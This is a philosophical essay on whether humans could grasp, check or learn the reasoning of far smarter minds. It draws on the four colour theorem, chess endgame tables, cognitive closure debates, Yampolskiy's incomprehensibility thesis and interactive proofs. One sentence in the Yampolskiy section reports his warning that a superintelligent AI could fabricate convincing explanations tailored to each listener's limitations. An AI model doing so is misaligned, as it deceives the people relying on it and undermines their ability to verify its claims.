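According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie suggested this in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood pointed out a mistake in it eleven years later. The proof that finally succeeded used Kempe's strategy, as Womack (1993) explains in *The Crucial Role of Proof*.

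Kempe supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. He showed that it must contain a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. He then tried to show that in each case a smaller map would also need five colours, which would be a contradiction. His argument worked for two, three and four neighbours but failed for five.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced Kempe's four cases with a much longer list of arrangements of countries. Womack puts the number at 1,478, while *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) gives 1,834. A person could check in a month or two that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these arrangements. Appel and Haken used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that such a map could not contain any of them. One arrangement, surrounded by a ring of 14 countries,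 had 199,291 colourings to check.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Appel and Haken's account of what a reader had to get through: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. A reader who did so still had to trust the computer's results. The referees reviewed that part by running a separate computer program.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what they meant by "proof". He said that proofs are convincing, formalisable (someone could rewrite them in a precise logical language) and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole proof and check it. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and presumably formalisable, but nobody can survey it in a lifetime. Mathematicians therefore believe the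 theorem partly because they trust that the computer and its program worked properly. That trust rests on experience, as a physicist's trust in a measuring instrument does. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem that people knew through experience instead of by reasoning alone.

He compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, but for some steps he writes only "proof too long, but I have verified it". Other Martians can reconstruct only some of these steps. Because Simon is so brilliant, they accept his results anyway and cite them in their own proofs with the words "Simon says".

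Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Surveyability lets us assure ourselves that a proof is correct, but it is not part of what makes something a proof. If a good mathematician produces a proof too complex for a reader to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. On Teller's view, computers extend our means of checking, as pencils and logarithm tables did earlier.

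I think Teller is right about the word "proof". If only surveyable arguments counted as proofs, the same pages could be a proof for a reader with an IQ of 400, who might work through all the colourings in an afternoon, but not for us. His reply does little to weaken Tymoczko's point about knowledge, though. A correct proof may exist even if no one can read it, but someone who cannot read it needs another reason to believe the theorem.

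That other reason can be very good. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that human calculation also depends on experience. In their example, anyone who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by making pairs and gets 5,050 is trusting that they wrote the numbers down properly and added them correctly. People can also read every line of a proof and miss a mistake, as Kempe's readers did. In *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023), Paulson considers machines much harder to convince than a knowledgeable mathematician. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) includes an anecdote of Appel's about a talk Haken's son gave on the result at Berkeley. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

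Womack considers it important that we know how computers work but have no idea how Simon does. A population with an IQ of 400 would be in Simon's position, so we would have less reason to trust its word alone than a well-tested program. It could get around this by writing its reasoning as a formal proof that a computer can check step by step, as mathematicians did for the four-colour theorem in 2005. We would then have to trust only the checking program and our own reading of the statement being proved.

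None of this helps anyone grasp why the theorem is true. Secco and Pereira note that Tymoczko used "survey" sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for going through it step by step. They prefer Bassler's 2006 distinction between local surveyability, the ability to verify each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see that the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The first is close to checking a proof and the second to grasping it. In the four-colour proof, mathematicians can see how the overall strategy establishes the theorem, although they cannot go through the calculations themselves.

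They want more than to see the strategy, though. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, observes that no proof has ever let a reader say, "I see now why any map can be colored using only four colors." The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote in 1991 that he would be much happier with a proof that did not need a computer, but accepted Appel and Haken's because "beggars cannot be choosers". *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes him, along with Jensen and Toft, who thought it naive to assume that "every provable theorem has an intellectually satisfying proof".

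If they are right, people may fail to grasp a result either because the explanation is too difficult for them or because there is no explanation beyond a long list of cases that all happen to work out. In the first case, a much smarter mind would help by finding the explanation and perhaps simplifying it. In the second, it would have nothing to explain, though it might tire less while checking the list.

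### Forced wins in chess

Endgame tables give the result of perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left. To make one, a computer starts with all the checkmates and works backwards, finding the positions from which a player can force mate in one move, then in two, and so on.

Some of the wins take hundreds of moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives a record of 262 moves to checkmate for six pieces, counting the kings, and 549 for seven. Researchers often prefer to count only the moves until a capture or pawn promotion, because a few easy exchanges at the start can inflate the count to checkmate. By that measure, the record is 517 moves for seven pieces, and 584 for the eight-piece endings without pawns that Marc Bourzutschky had examined by 2022. There is little doubt about these results. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases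 are complete* reports that a separately computed set of tables also has a longest line of 1,034 half-moves, or 517 moves.

In a forced win in chess, the player's aim is obvious, the outcome is certain, and a computer can check every move. Yet strong players often cannot explain why the moves work. In ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, a group of experts had to decide which of two positions from the same forced win came first. The positions were twelve moves apart, and at each of those moves the attacker had only one way to keep the win. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, burst out laughing because both positions were equally obscure.

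People can learn to understand some of the shorter wins. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how Peter Leko, a 14-year-old prodigy, was sure he could win with a queen against a rook, but failed against a computer with perfect information. He worked out the method in his head, in bed in the dark, and at breakfast the next day he announced that he had found it and won without a mistake. *A Database as a Second* describes how the grandmaster Jan Timman used published computer analysis to prepare for an adjourned game against Jonathan Speelman at Linares in 1992. The game could have led to an ending with two bishops against a knight, and Timman won.

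These examples show that experts don't always stay baffled. But the long wins are a poor model of a conversation with a smarter mind, because a table lists moves without giving reasons. Nobody knows whether the 549-move win has an explanation that a person could learn. If it does, a mind with an IQ of 400 might find it and teach it to us.

### One argument and a whole way of thinking

The student who grasps the domino argument has understood one piece of reasoning. To understand how the mathematician thinks, she would also have to learn the mathematician's concepts and sense of what matters. The central concept here is an invariant, something that stays the same whatever moves one makes. A mathematician who meets a new puzzle of this kind looks for an invariant early on, and has some idea of which puzzles are worth working on. The student might follow twenty such arguments, one at a time,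 before she starts to think this way.

People can also understand a way of thinking without accepting its conclusions. A historian can learn why alchemists expected to turn lead into gold, which experiments impressed them and what they would have tried next, without believing any of it.

Mathematicians pass on their concepts partly through proofs. Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem was wrong, but it gave later mathematicians the strategy that Appel and Haken used almost a century afterwards. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable as a source of knowledge, and Kempe's proof is a good example. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) makes a related point, citing the philosopher Yehuda Rav's view that a proof contains much more knowledge than the theorem it proves. The paper raises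 the concern that certified proofs will become abundant while human understanding lags behind, which recent AI-made proofs have made more pressing.

To teach us an argument, members of the imagined population might translate it into thousands of small steps that we could check, but the translation might leave out the concepts that made the argument natural to them. We could then accept many of their results and still not know why they had asked those questions.

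### What a community can understand

Mathematicians often rely on work that no single person has checked. The best-known example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, such as the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

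About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the effort, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. But one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, adding more than a thousand pages. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) asks whether mathematicians can verify proofs objectively or whether a reviewer's experience and prejudices must play a part. In this case, people had to judge whose work they could rely on, and for about twenty years many of them wrongly thought the proof was finished.

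The classification differs from the four-colour proof because people wrote and grasped its parts. A specialist could explain why a particular article worked, and a few people knew how the articles fitted together, so the community understood the proof in a way that no member did alone. That understanding can be lost if the people with the overview retire without successors. The articles would remain, but others might need years to work out how they fit together. Partly for this reason, Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began to write a simpler and better organised version.

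A group of people can understand an argument that is far too long for any one of them, as long as it divides into parts that individuals can grasp and someone can see how the parts fit together. But if a single idea required a person to hold fifty things in mind at once, adding more people might not help.

### One question for each grade

The question "could people understand such minds?" therefore needs a separate answer for each grade of understanding:

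1. Could we tell what they want?
2. Could we know that their conclusions are true, even if we could not follow the reasoning?
3. Could we check each step, either ourselves or with machines that we have good reason to trust?
4. Could we grasp why their reasoning works, individually or as a community, and eventually learn the way of thinking behind it?
5. Could we have found the reasoning ourselves?

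## Whether some thoughts are beyond any human

People disagree most about the fourth question, whether we could understand the population's reasoning. Some philosophers think there are truths no human could understand, no matter how patiently someone explained them. Others think humans can understand anything that anyone can explain. Most of these philosophers were not writing about an IQ of 400, and some of the limits they describe would also apply to the imagined population.

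### The argument for cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the idea of cognitive closure in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, even though electrons exist. McGinn sees no reason why humans should be able to form every concept that a true science needs.

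He imagines a mind that can form concepts only by copying what it perceives. Such a mind could never think of atoms. It might notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but the explanation would always escape it. McGinn thinks humans are in the same position with consciousness, for these reasons:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, since the alternative is a miracle.
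2. We can't discover this property by introspection, which shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
3. We can't perceive it in the brain, because our senses show us only things in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems able to explain experience.
4. We can't infer it from what we perceive in the brain, because physical observations only ever call for physical explanations.
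5. We have no other way to form a concept of it.

If all five are true, we are cognitively closed to the property and to the theory that describes it. McGinn adds that a full theory would have to cover bats, which navigate by echoes. Anyone who understood how a bat's brain produces its experiences would have to know what those experiences are like. Humans cannot form a concept of those experiences, just as a person born blind cannot form the concept of seeing red.

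Premise 4 is open to doubt. Researchers can ask people what they feel while observing their brains, and look for a theory of why the two go together, rather than one that explains only the brain observations. McGinn could reply that nobody has any idea what such a theory would look like. That is true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying nobody could ever have one.

In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu raises a different problem. McGinn claims that a naturalist solution exists and that we cannot find it. Demircioğlu accepts that both claims could be true, but argues that McGinn's reasons for the second conflict with the first. The conflict could arise from premise 3, because if spatial properties are the wrong kind of thing to explain consciousness, it is hard to say what natural property of a brain could explain it.

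Even if McGinn is right, his example doesn't show that the imagined population could understand something we can't. He says in a footnote that a large increase in general intelligence would not remove the limit, and that descendants with much bigger frontal lobes would still be stumped if they formed their concepts of the world through perception and introspection. Hsu's engineered people would form concepts that way, so they would find consciousness as baffling as we do. McGinn thinks the problem might be easy for a mind that thought about brains and experiences as we think about numbers, without perceiving them. Such a mind would differ from ours in its design but would not need a higher IQ.

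In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor summarizes McGinn's view as being that we are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way", and suggests that the two may be equivalent. They are quite different for the thought experiment, because more intelligence would help in the first case but might not in the second.

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) gives a general argument that human understanding has limits. He distinguishes problems, which are within our cognitive range, from mysteries, which are outside it. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings. Because our minds are biological too, he expects the design that gives them some abilities to rule out others. No amount of training will teach a rat to run a maze based on prime numbers, because rats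 lack the concept. What is a mystery to one species may be simple for another, and a differently built intelligence might easily solve some of the questions we can't.

Chomsky calls it a "truism" that human minds have limits, and this is hard to deny. But we can accept it without knowing where the limits are, or whether any explanation lies beyond them. Chomsky also notes that ants and bees navigate in ways no human can, but that we can sometimes match them with instruments. Inborn limits may therefore matter less to a species that makes tools.

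### Truths that humans could not conceive

In his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued against the view that whatever exists must be something humans could conceive. The view seemed to him "crazily self-important" for such a small part of the universe. He imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine. Some truths, including much of mathematics, are beyond them, and we know this because we understand those truths ourselves. People as far above us as we are above the nine-year-olds might know in the same way that some truths are beyond us.

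*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) describes the argument Nagel was trying to answer, which concludes that talk of the inconceivable makes no sense. To talk about things we could never conceive, we have to use general concepts such as existence, and Nagel's opponents say these reach no further than our more specific concepts of the kinds of things that can exist. Edward thinks Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds shows only why Nagel's view is intuitive. Nagel's opponents already know this and presumably have reasons for rejecting the view, but Nagel doesn't discuss those reasons. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will.

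Edward offers his own example, in which a child who knows the rules of chess watches a game that ends when one player resigns. The child asks why, and the players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. They demonstrate on the board, but the child still can't follow. Tests show that the child can understand simple forced mates but will never understand one like this. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as a king and a move.

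The child has all the necessary concepts but can't put them together, whereas McGinn's blind person lacks a concept. Better teaching, or more time and paper, might help someone who has trouble combining ideas. It is much less clear what would help someone who cannot form one of the ideas.

Nagel's comparison is about as strong as the earlier one between a child and an adult. It makes it easy to believe that there could be inconceivable truths, and philosophers who call that possibility meaningless have to explain what is wrong with the comparison. But although we can name truths that are beyond a nine-year-old, nobody can name one that is beyond every adult.

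### Whether failure is evidence of closure

People often suspect closure when centuries of work on a problem have failed. McGinn himself says that long failure is suggestive but "scarcely conclusive". For example, generations of excellent mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem after Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637. In 1990 someone could have concluded from three and a half centuries of failure that a proof was beyond human minds, but Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994.

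Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set three conditions for a thought to be beyond any human. First, the obstacle must be in us. The edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because no other observer in our place could see past it either. Second, the obstacle must be one of principle, which rules out problems that are unsolved because nobody has had the time, money or interest. Third, a true theory must be completely out of our reach.

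Vlerick and Boudry's main objection is that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand", which are having an accurate account of something and finding a theory intuitive. McGinn describes how baffled we feel when we try to connect the brain with experience. Vlerick and Boudry reply that this shows at most that the true theory would never feel intelligible to us, and that we might still discover it, write it down and use it.

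The history of gravity, as Chomsky tells it, is an example of this. Physicists of the 17th century thought that one object could move another only by touching it. In Newton's theory, the sun pulled on the planets across empty space, which Newton himself called a great absurdity. So he and his critics had an extremely accurate theory that made no sense to them. Later physicists stopped worrying about that. Chomsky takes this to mean that scientists quietly lowered their aims, from making the world intelligible to making theories about it intelligible. But physicists can summarise Newton's theory, vary it and apply it to new cases, which is enough to count as grasping it in the sense used here.

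Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019), in *The end of science?*, argue that believers in permanent mysteries often confuse several kinds of cognitive limitation. In a popular version of the argument, The Conversation's *Human intelligence* points out that our unaided senses cannot detect X-rays or gravitational waves, but people have built instruments that can. People also have tools for thinking, which they can combine without any obvious end. *The end of science?* therefore challenges anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery to show that no combination of tools would bring us closer to a solution.

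That is almost impossible to show, and failing to show it would not mean that people can solve every problem. The tools are also better at some jobs than others. An X-ray detector turns something invisible into a picture or a number, but a person still has to form the concepts that explain it. Still, the challenge is a fair reply to anyone who judges what humanity can understand by what one unaided brain can do.

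### The universality thesis

The physicist David Deutsch rejects cognitive closure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Chomsky describes Deutsch as thinking that possible progress has been "unbounded" since the Enlightenment taught people to look for the best explanations.

Chomsky replies that something can be infinite and still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are Greek. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but most real numbers, such as the square root of 2, are not among them. In the same way, people could go on finding better explanations forever and never reach some of the true ones.

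The logic is right, but in both of his examples people got past the limit. English speakers can learn Greek, and mathematicians who began with whole numbers went on to invent the real numbers. Deutsch could say that this ability to extend our concepts makes us universal. Chomsky could reply that we would notice only the extensions we managed to make.

The best support for Deutsch's view comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing analysed how a human clerk calculates with pencil and paper. The clerk reads a symbol, writes another, moves along the page and remembers which rule comes next. Turing described simple machines that work this way and showed that one of them, given the right instructions and enough paper, can carry out any computation that any of the others can. A person following written instructions can do the same. If everything that happens in a smarter mind is a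 computation, a patient human with enough paper could carry out every step of its thinking. The smarter mind would have more speed and memory, but we can add to both with tools.

This argument depends heavily on the phrase "enough paper". A processor that runs 2 billion steps a second would finish a trillion-step piece of reasoning in about eight minutes. A person doing one step a second, without sleep, would need about 31,700 years. Someone who worked eight hours every day for fifty years would complete about 0.05 percent of it. With one slip in every 10,000 steps, the full trillion steps would contain about 100 million mistakes.

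A million people could do the job in under twelve days if they divided it evenly and worked at the same time. But if each step depends on the result of the one before, extra people can only take turns. Humans could then complete the trillion steps only if we ignore how long people live.

### Carrying out steps without grasping them

A more serious objection is that a person can carry out the steps of a computation without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules to choose which symbols to send back, and Chinese speakers read them as sensible answers. Searle wanted to show that running a program is not enough for understanding, and philosophers still argue about whether he succeeded.

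The best-known reply to Searle is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. But people who make this reply agree that the man himself does not. So even if a human clerk worked through every step of a superintelligent mind's thinking, the whole system might understand something the clerk didn't. Turing's result shows that people with enough time can reproduce such a mind's conclusions, but not that they can understand them.

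J. Storrs Hall used Searle's room for a different purpose in a post for the Foresight Institute. He notes that some people will pass a test that others would fail however much time they had. But he argues that if an AI is an ordinary computer program, anyone intelligent enough to run it with pencil and paper is, in one sense, as intelligent as any mind could be. Hall estimates "probably a quadrillion-to-one slowdown". At that rate, one second of the program's thinking would take the person in the room about 32 million years.

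Hall then asks how much the program could improve if the person in the room never worked any faster. He suggests measuring how efficiently a program thinks by dividing its intelligence, including speed, by the number of operations per second. If better programming could raise this figure without limit, one man shuffling cards could eventually make the room converse at normal speed, which is clearly impossible. There must therefore be a limit to how much intelligence each operation can yield. The argument doesn't show where that limit is, and it could be far above what the human brain achieves.

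Defenders of the universality thesis can say that people understand long computations by finding shorter descriptions of them, without claiming that the clerk understands. In a discussion of unthinkable thoughts that DragonGod started, one contributor makes this case, describing general intelligence as the ability to take any mathematical structure, pack parts of it into abstractions that use little memory, and then reason with the abstractions. The colouring argument about dominoes is an example, because it replaces an enormous number of attempts with two colours and a count.

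This is a much better defence, but it adds a premise that doesn't follow from the theory of computation. It assumes that every explanation can be divided into pieces small enough for a human mind, with something at each level that a person can see as a whole. Many explanations can, including almost everything in a textbook. An idea that depended on how fifty things all affected one another at once might not, and in that case more paper would give us room to write the idea down without helping us understand it.

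### A difference of kind or of amount

DragonGod believes that humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters, the ability to learn anything, and that there is no higher one. He thinks people can solve problems that chimpanzees never will because chimpanzees lack this ability. A superintelligent AI might solve in a few years what would take human scientists centuries, but he isn't convinced that it could solve anything we never would. He concedes that the ability to think about many things at once might be a huge advantage.

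One reply to DragonGod is to ask whether his claim is true of a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. If a sharp line separates minds that can learn anything from minds that can't, we should be able to say where it is. If the line is blurred, a mind far above ours might be more of a universal learner than the smartest human. DragonGod could answer that people with low scores can also learn anything, only more slowly. But it is hard to believe that they could learn quantum physics, and the claim is hard to test because nobody has unlimited time.

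Another reply is that people recognise a difference of kind only after seeing its results. Humans are somewhat better than apes at language and abstract thought, and we call this a difference of kind because we know what it led to. Before humans had done anything remarkable, an observer might have called this advantage a small difference of degree. We could easily make the same mistake about a mind that merely remembers more and thinks faster.

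One participant suggests a test in which a powerful being puts you in a simulated universe and tells you there is a way out that would be obvious to a mind like its own. You have eternal youth, unlimited resources and every book ever written, and you can invite anyone who isn't smarter than you to help. Would you eventually get out? People in this test have all the time and memory that the universality thesis requires, and it still isn't obvious that they would escape. However, the test is about whether we could find an idea ourselves, which is harder than understanding it once someone explains it.

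The risk researcher David Manheim has asked whether the idea of achievements inaccessible to human minds is coherent. A chess program far stronger than any human still plays chess, and people can mostly follow its games. A city that no human could make sense of would be a bad city, because people have to live there. Manheim also imagines music that sounds to us like static but is full of brilliant structure. He isn't sure that calling it genius would mean anything if nobody could tell it from gibberish.

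A commenter answered that we could test in practice whether the static has structure we are missing, by seeing whether other superintelligent minds can predict what comes next or store it in far less space than real noise would need. Manheim accepted that music was a poor example, since people can already make puzzles that nobody can solve. He narrowed his question to whether problems that matter, such as reversing ageing, have solutions that a superintelligence could understand but humans could not.

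The idea of an inaccessible achievement is therefore coherent, since we could have good evidence of a pattern without perceiving it ourselves. That doesn't tell us whether such achievements would be common. Another participant thought that anyone who says human minds can reach everything has to prove it. But people who say we can't reach some particular thing are also making a claim, and nobody in either discussion could prove their case.

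### Yampolskiy's incomprehensibility thesis

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to show that such limits exist for advanced AI. His first claim, unexplainability, is that some of an AI's decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

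His example is an AI that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide who gets a mortgage. If the AI lists all hundred facts and how much weight it gives each one, the applicant learns very little. If it mentions only the two most important, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and might have changed the result.

This trade-off is real, but much of Yampolskiy's conclusion comes from requiring complete accuracy. He himself points out that we never understand other people's decisions that well, or our own. An applicant who is told that she would have got the loan with half as much debt has learned something true and useful, even though the explanation leaves out most of the calculation. And if the two main facts nearly always determine the decision, the explanation can include how often they don't.

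Yampolskiy also argues from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits, but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. He concludes that some decisions have no exact explanation shorter than the full model. But nearly all of those strings are random noise, and an intelligent mind's decisions usually depend on patterns in the world. The counting argument does not show how many of that mind's important decisions would be like noise.

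He also argues that a human brain has only a finite number of possible states, so it cannot fully understand a mind with more. This is correct if full understanding means having a separate mental state for each state of the other mind. But by that standard, nobody fully understands a large library or a person with a slightly bigger brain. People understand large things by ignoring most of the detail.

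Yampolskiy's best-known prediction is that any concept requiring a "relative IQ of above 250" would be beyond human understanding, because no person has ever tested that high. An IQ so far above the range of real tests has no clear meaning. The prediction is also nearly true by definition, since nobody can understand a concept that takes more ability than anyone has, and it doesn't establish whether any such concepts exist. Yampolskiy himself says that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it, so people might still be able to understand ideas that only a mind with an IQ of 400 could discover.

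Yampolskiy is more persuasive when he compares different kinds of machine. A machine with a small, fixed memory cannot check whether a long enough row of nested brackets closes properly, because it cannot store the number of open brackets, but it can do so if it has unlimited paper to write on. This difference in what the two machines can do is proven, and it holds however fast either one runs. But it supports Deutsch as much as Yampolskiy, because humans can also use paper.

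Yampolskiy also warns that a superintelligent AI could invent convincing explanations tailored to each listener's limitations. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction helps explain why this could work, since a false theory can give someone a strong sense of understanding. Feeling that you understand an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is correct, especially if it comes from someone much cleverer than you.

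### Bigger brains and processes without shortcuts

In his May 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram asks what a mind with a thousand times as many neurons as ours could do. He returns to the processes he described to Rucker, which have no shortcut to their result, and calls this property computational irreducibility.

One of Wolfram's best-known examples is a pattern of black and white cells that grows one row at a time. A new cell is black if either the cell to its upper left is black or at least one of the cells directly above and to its upper right is black, but not both. The rule is simple, but nobody has found a real shortcut to the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row, or proved that none exists. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 does have a shortcut, because they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Wolfram calls cases where a shortcut exists "pockets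 of computational reducibility", and he sees science as the gradual discovery of more of them.

In his view, a bigger brain could keep track of more of these pockets. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and a larger mind might use millions. It could work with larger abstractions, hold longer nested sentences in mind and control more things at once. People learned to fly helicopters, for example, but could not fly quadcopters until computers handled most of the control.

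The population couldn't find a shortcut through a computationally irreducible process either, though it could perhaps run the process for longer. If it worked out the millionth row of a cellular automaton, it could tell us the colour of the middle cell but might have no explanation to give us, just as there may be no explanation of why the four-colour theorem is true.

Wolfram is less definite about whether we could learn a bigger brain's abstractions. He thinks such a brain could give us rough, simplified versions of its ideas, but that we might miss many of its concepts. He compares us to a dog that hears people discussing philosophy and recognizes only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he says most advanced abstractions stop feeling different in kind once he has understood them. Some ideas in his programming language seemed very obscure forty years ago, and he says learning them now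 takes only education.

Wolfram reports that people usually learn such ideas one level at a time, after months or years with examples. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn from the population, but the lessons could be very long. If an idea rested on a hundred levels of abstraction and each took a year to absorb, a student who started at twenty wouldn't finish until 120. Dividing the work among a community wouldn't shorten this much, because someone would still have to learn enough levels to understand the idea. Wolfram's evidence is mostly his own experience of designing a language and watching people learn it, so the pace he describes is only a rough guide.

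### Checking what one could not have found

The theory of computation gives much firmer results about checking. According to a well-known story, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked out 2^67 − 1 on a blackboard at a meeting in 1903, getting 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. He later said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but anyone in the audience could have checked the multiplication in a few minutes.

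Many problems, including timetabling and sudoku, seem to have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Computer scientists ask whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which is known as the P versus NP question. Most of them expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a smarter mind could often find solutions that we could never have found, and we could still check them.

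Some claims have no short proof. To show that White wins from a certain chess position, a player may have to deal with every possible reply by Black, and then every reply to the next move. In such cases a conversation can convince someone that the claim is true, even when a written proof would be too long to check.

Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend says that two balls which look identical to you are different colours. You hide them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask your friend whether you swapped them. Someone who was bluffing would be right half the time, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. If your friend gets 20 right in a row, you have excellent evidence that the balls differ, although you still can't see how.

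In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak checker, who asks questions that the prover cannot predict. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several colleagues, proved that a checker with a modest amount of time can use such a conversation to learn the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory. This holds even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. The result, known as IP = PSPACE, covers questions about who wins a chess-like game on a board of any size, provided the rules limit the number of moves.

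The method turns the prover's claim into a claim about the total of a sum that is too large for the checker to add up and is built from an algebraic formula with many variables. The prover states a shorter formula that is supposed to give the sum over every variable except one, which is left free. The checker confirms that this formula agrees with the claimed total, then picks a random number for the free variable and asks the prover to justify the formula's value there. Each round removes one variable, until the checker can do the remaining arithmetic alone.

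If the original claim is false, the prover has to give a false formula to match it. The false formula can agree with the true one at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If they agree at no more than ten points and the checker picks from a billion numbers at random, the prover has at most a one in 100 million chance of getting away with the lie in that round. Otherwise the prover has to lie again about a simpler formula, and the checker can catch the last lie with ordinary arithmetic.

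The guarantee holds even if the prover is dishonest, which matters if a mind is clever enough to make up convincing explanations. But the prover has to be able to do the work, and some of these problems may take too long even for a population with an IQ of 400. The claim must also be precise enough to turn into algebra, as "White wins from this position" is. "This treatment is safe" would first need an exact definition of "safe" and facts about human bodies that no proof can provide.

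For some kinds of claim, then, we could know that a much smarter mind's conclusion was true, either by checking its steps or, with nearly the same assurance, through a conversation with it. Even cognitive closure would not always prevent this. A colour-blind person can learn that two balls differ without learning what the colours look like, because the claim that they differ uses only familiar concepts. If the population's theory used a concept we couldn't form, we could not check the theory itself, but we could still test what it implied about things we can describe.

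We can't learn from these methods what the population wants. It could prove a hundred theorems to us without revealing why it chose them. The methods also don't help us find the reasoning ourselves, and the checker may learn very little about why the claim is true. Edward's child could choose any defence, play it against the winner and lose within four moves. After enough games, the child would have good reason to believe that the mate was forced, but still wouldn't understand how.

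We still don't know whether we could understand the population's reasoning. Deutsch may be right that we could, but computability doesn't show that every explanation divides into pieces that fit in a human mind. Chomsky and Nagel give good reasons to think our minds have limits, but they can't point to an idea that the population would understand and we could not. McGinn names a specific problem, but if he is right about why we can't solve it, a smarter population with minds like ours couldn't solve it either.

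## What machines that surpass experts show about human understanding

Nobody can test these arguments on a population with an IQ of 400. But machines already outperform experts at chess, Go and some kinds of mathematics, and people have tried to learn from them. Each attempt shows which grade of understanding people reached. The grades range from knowing the machine's goal to being able to find its reasoning themselves.

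### Chess and Go

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, so it could find ideas that no human had taught it. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters. Their preprint later appeared in the journal PNAS.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each board position into a long list of numbers. Schut's team searched these numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from similar lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and gave it two tests. First, a weaker version of the network had to learn the concept from examples and then pick the right moves in new positions. Second, the pattern had to be one that human games did not already account for.

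Four leading grandmasters then worked on puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts. They tried some unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves with no explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than they had at the start, though by very different amounts.

Using an idea in a new position is part of understanding it, so the grandmasters understood the ideas at least in part. But the study had only four players. It also compared each player only with their own earlier score, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from getting used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays. Still, the result is more encouraging than the 549-move wins in the endgame tables, which experts can replay but not explain.

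In a 2023 PNAS paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to compare 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves the program would have chosen. The quality of the human moves had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had recorded before, and those moves tended to be good.

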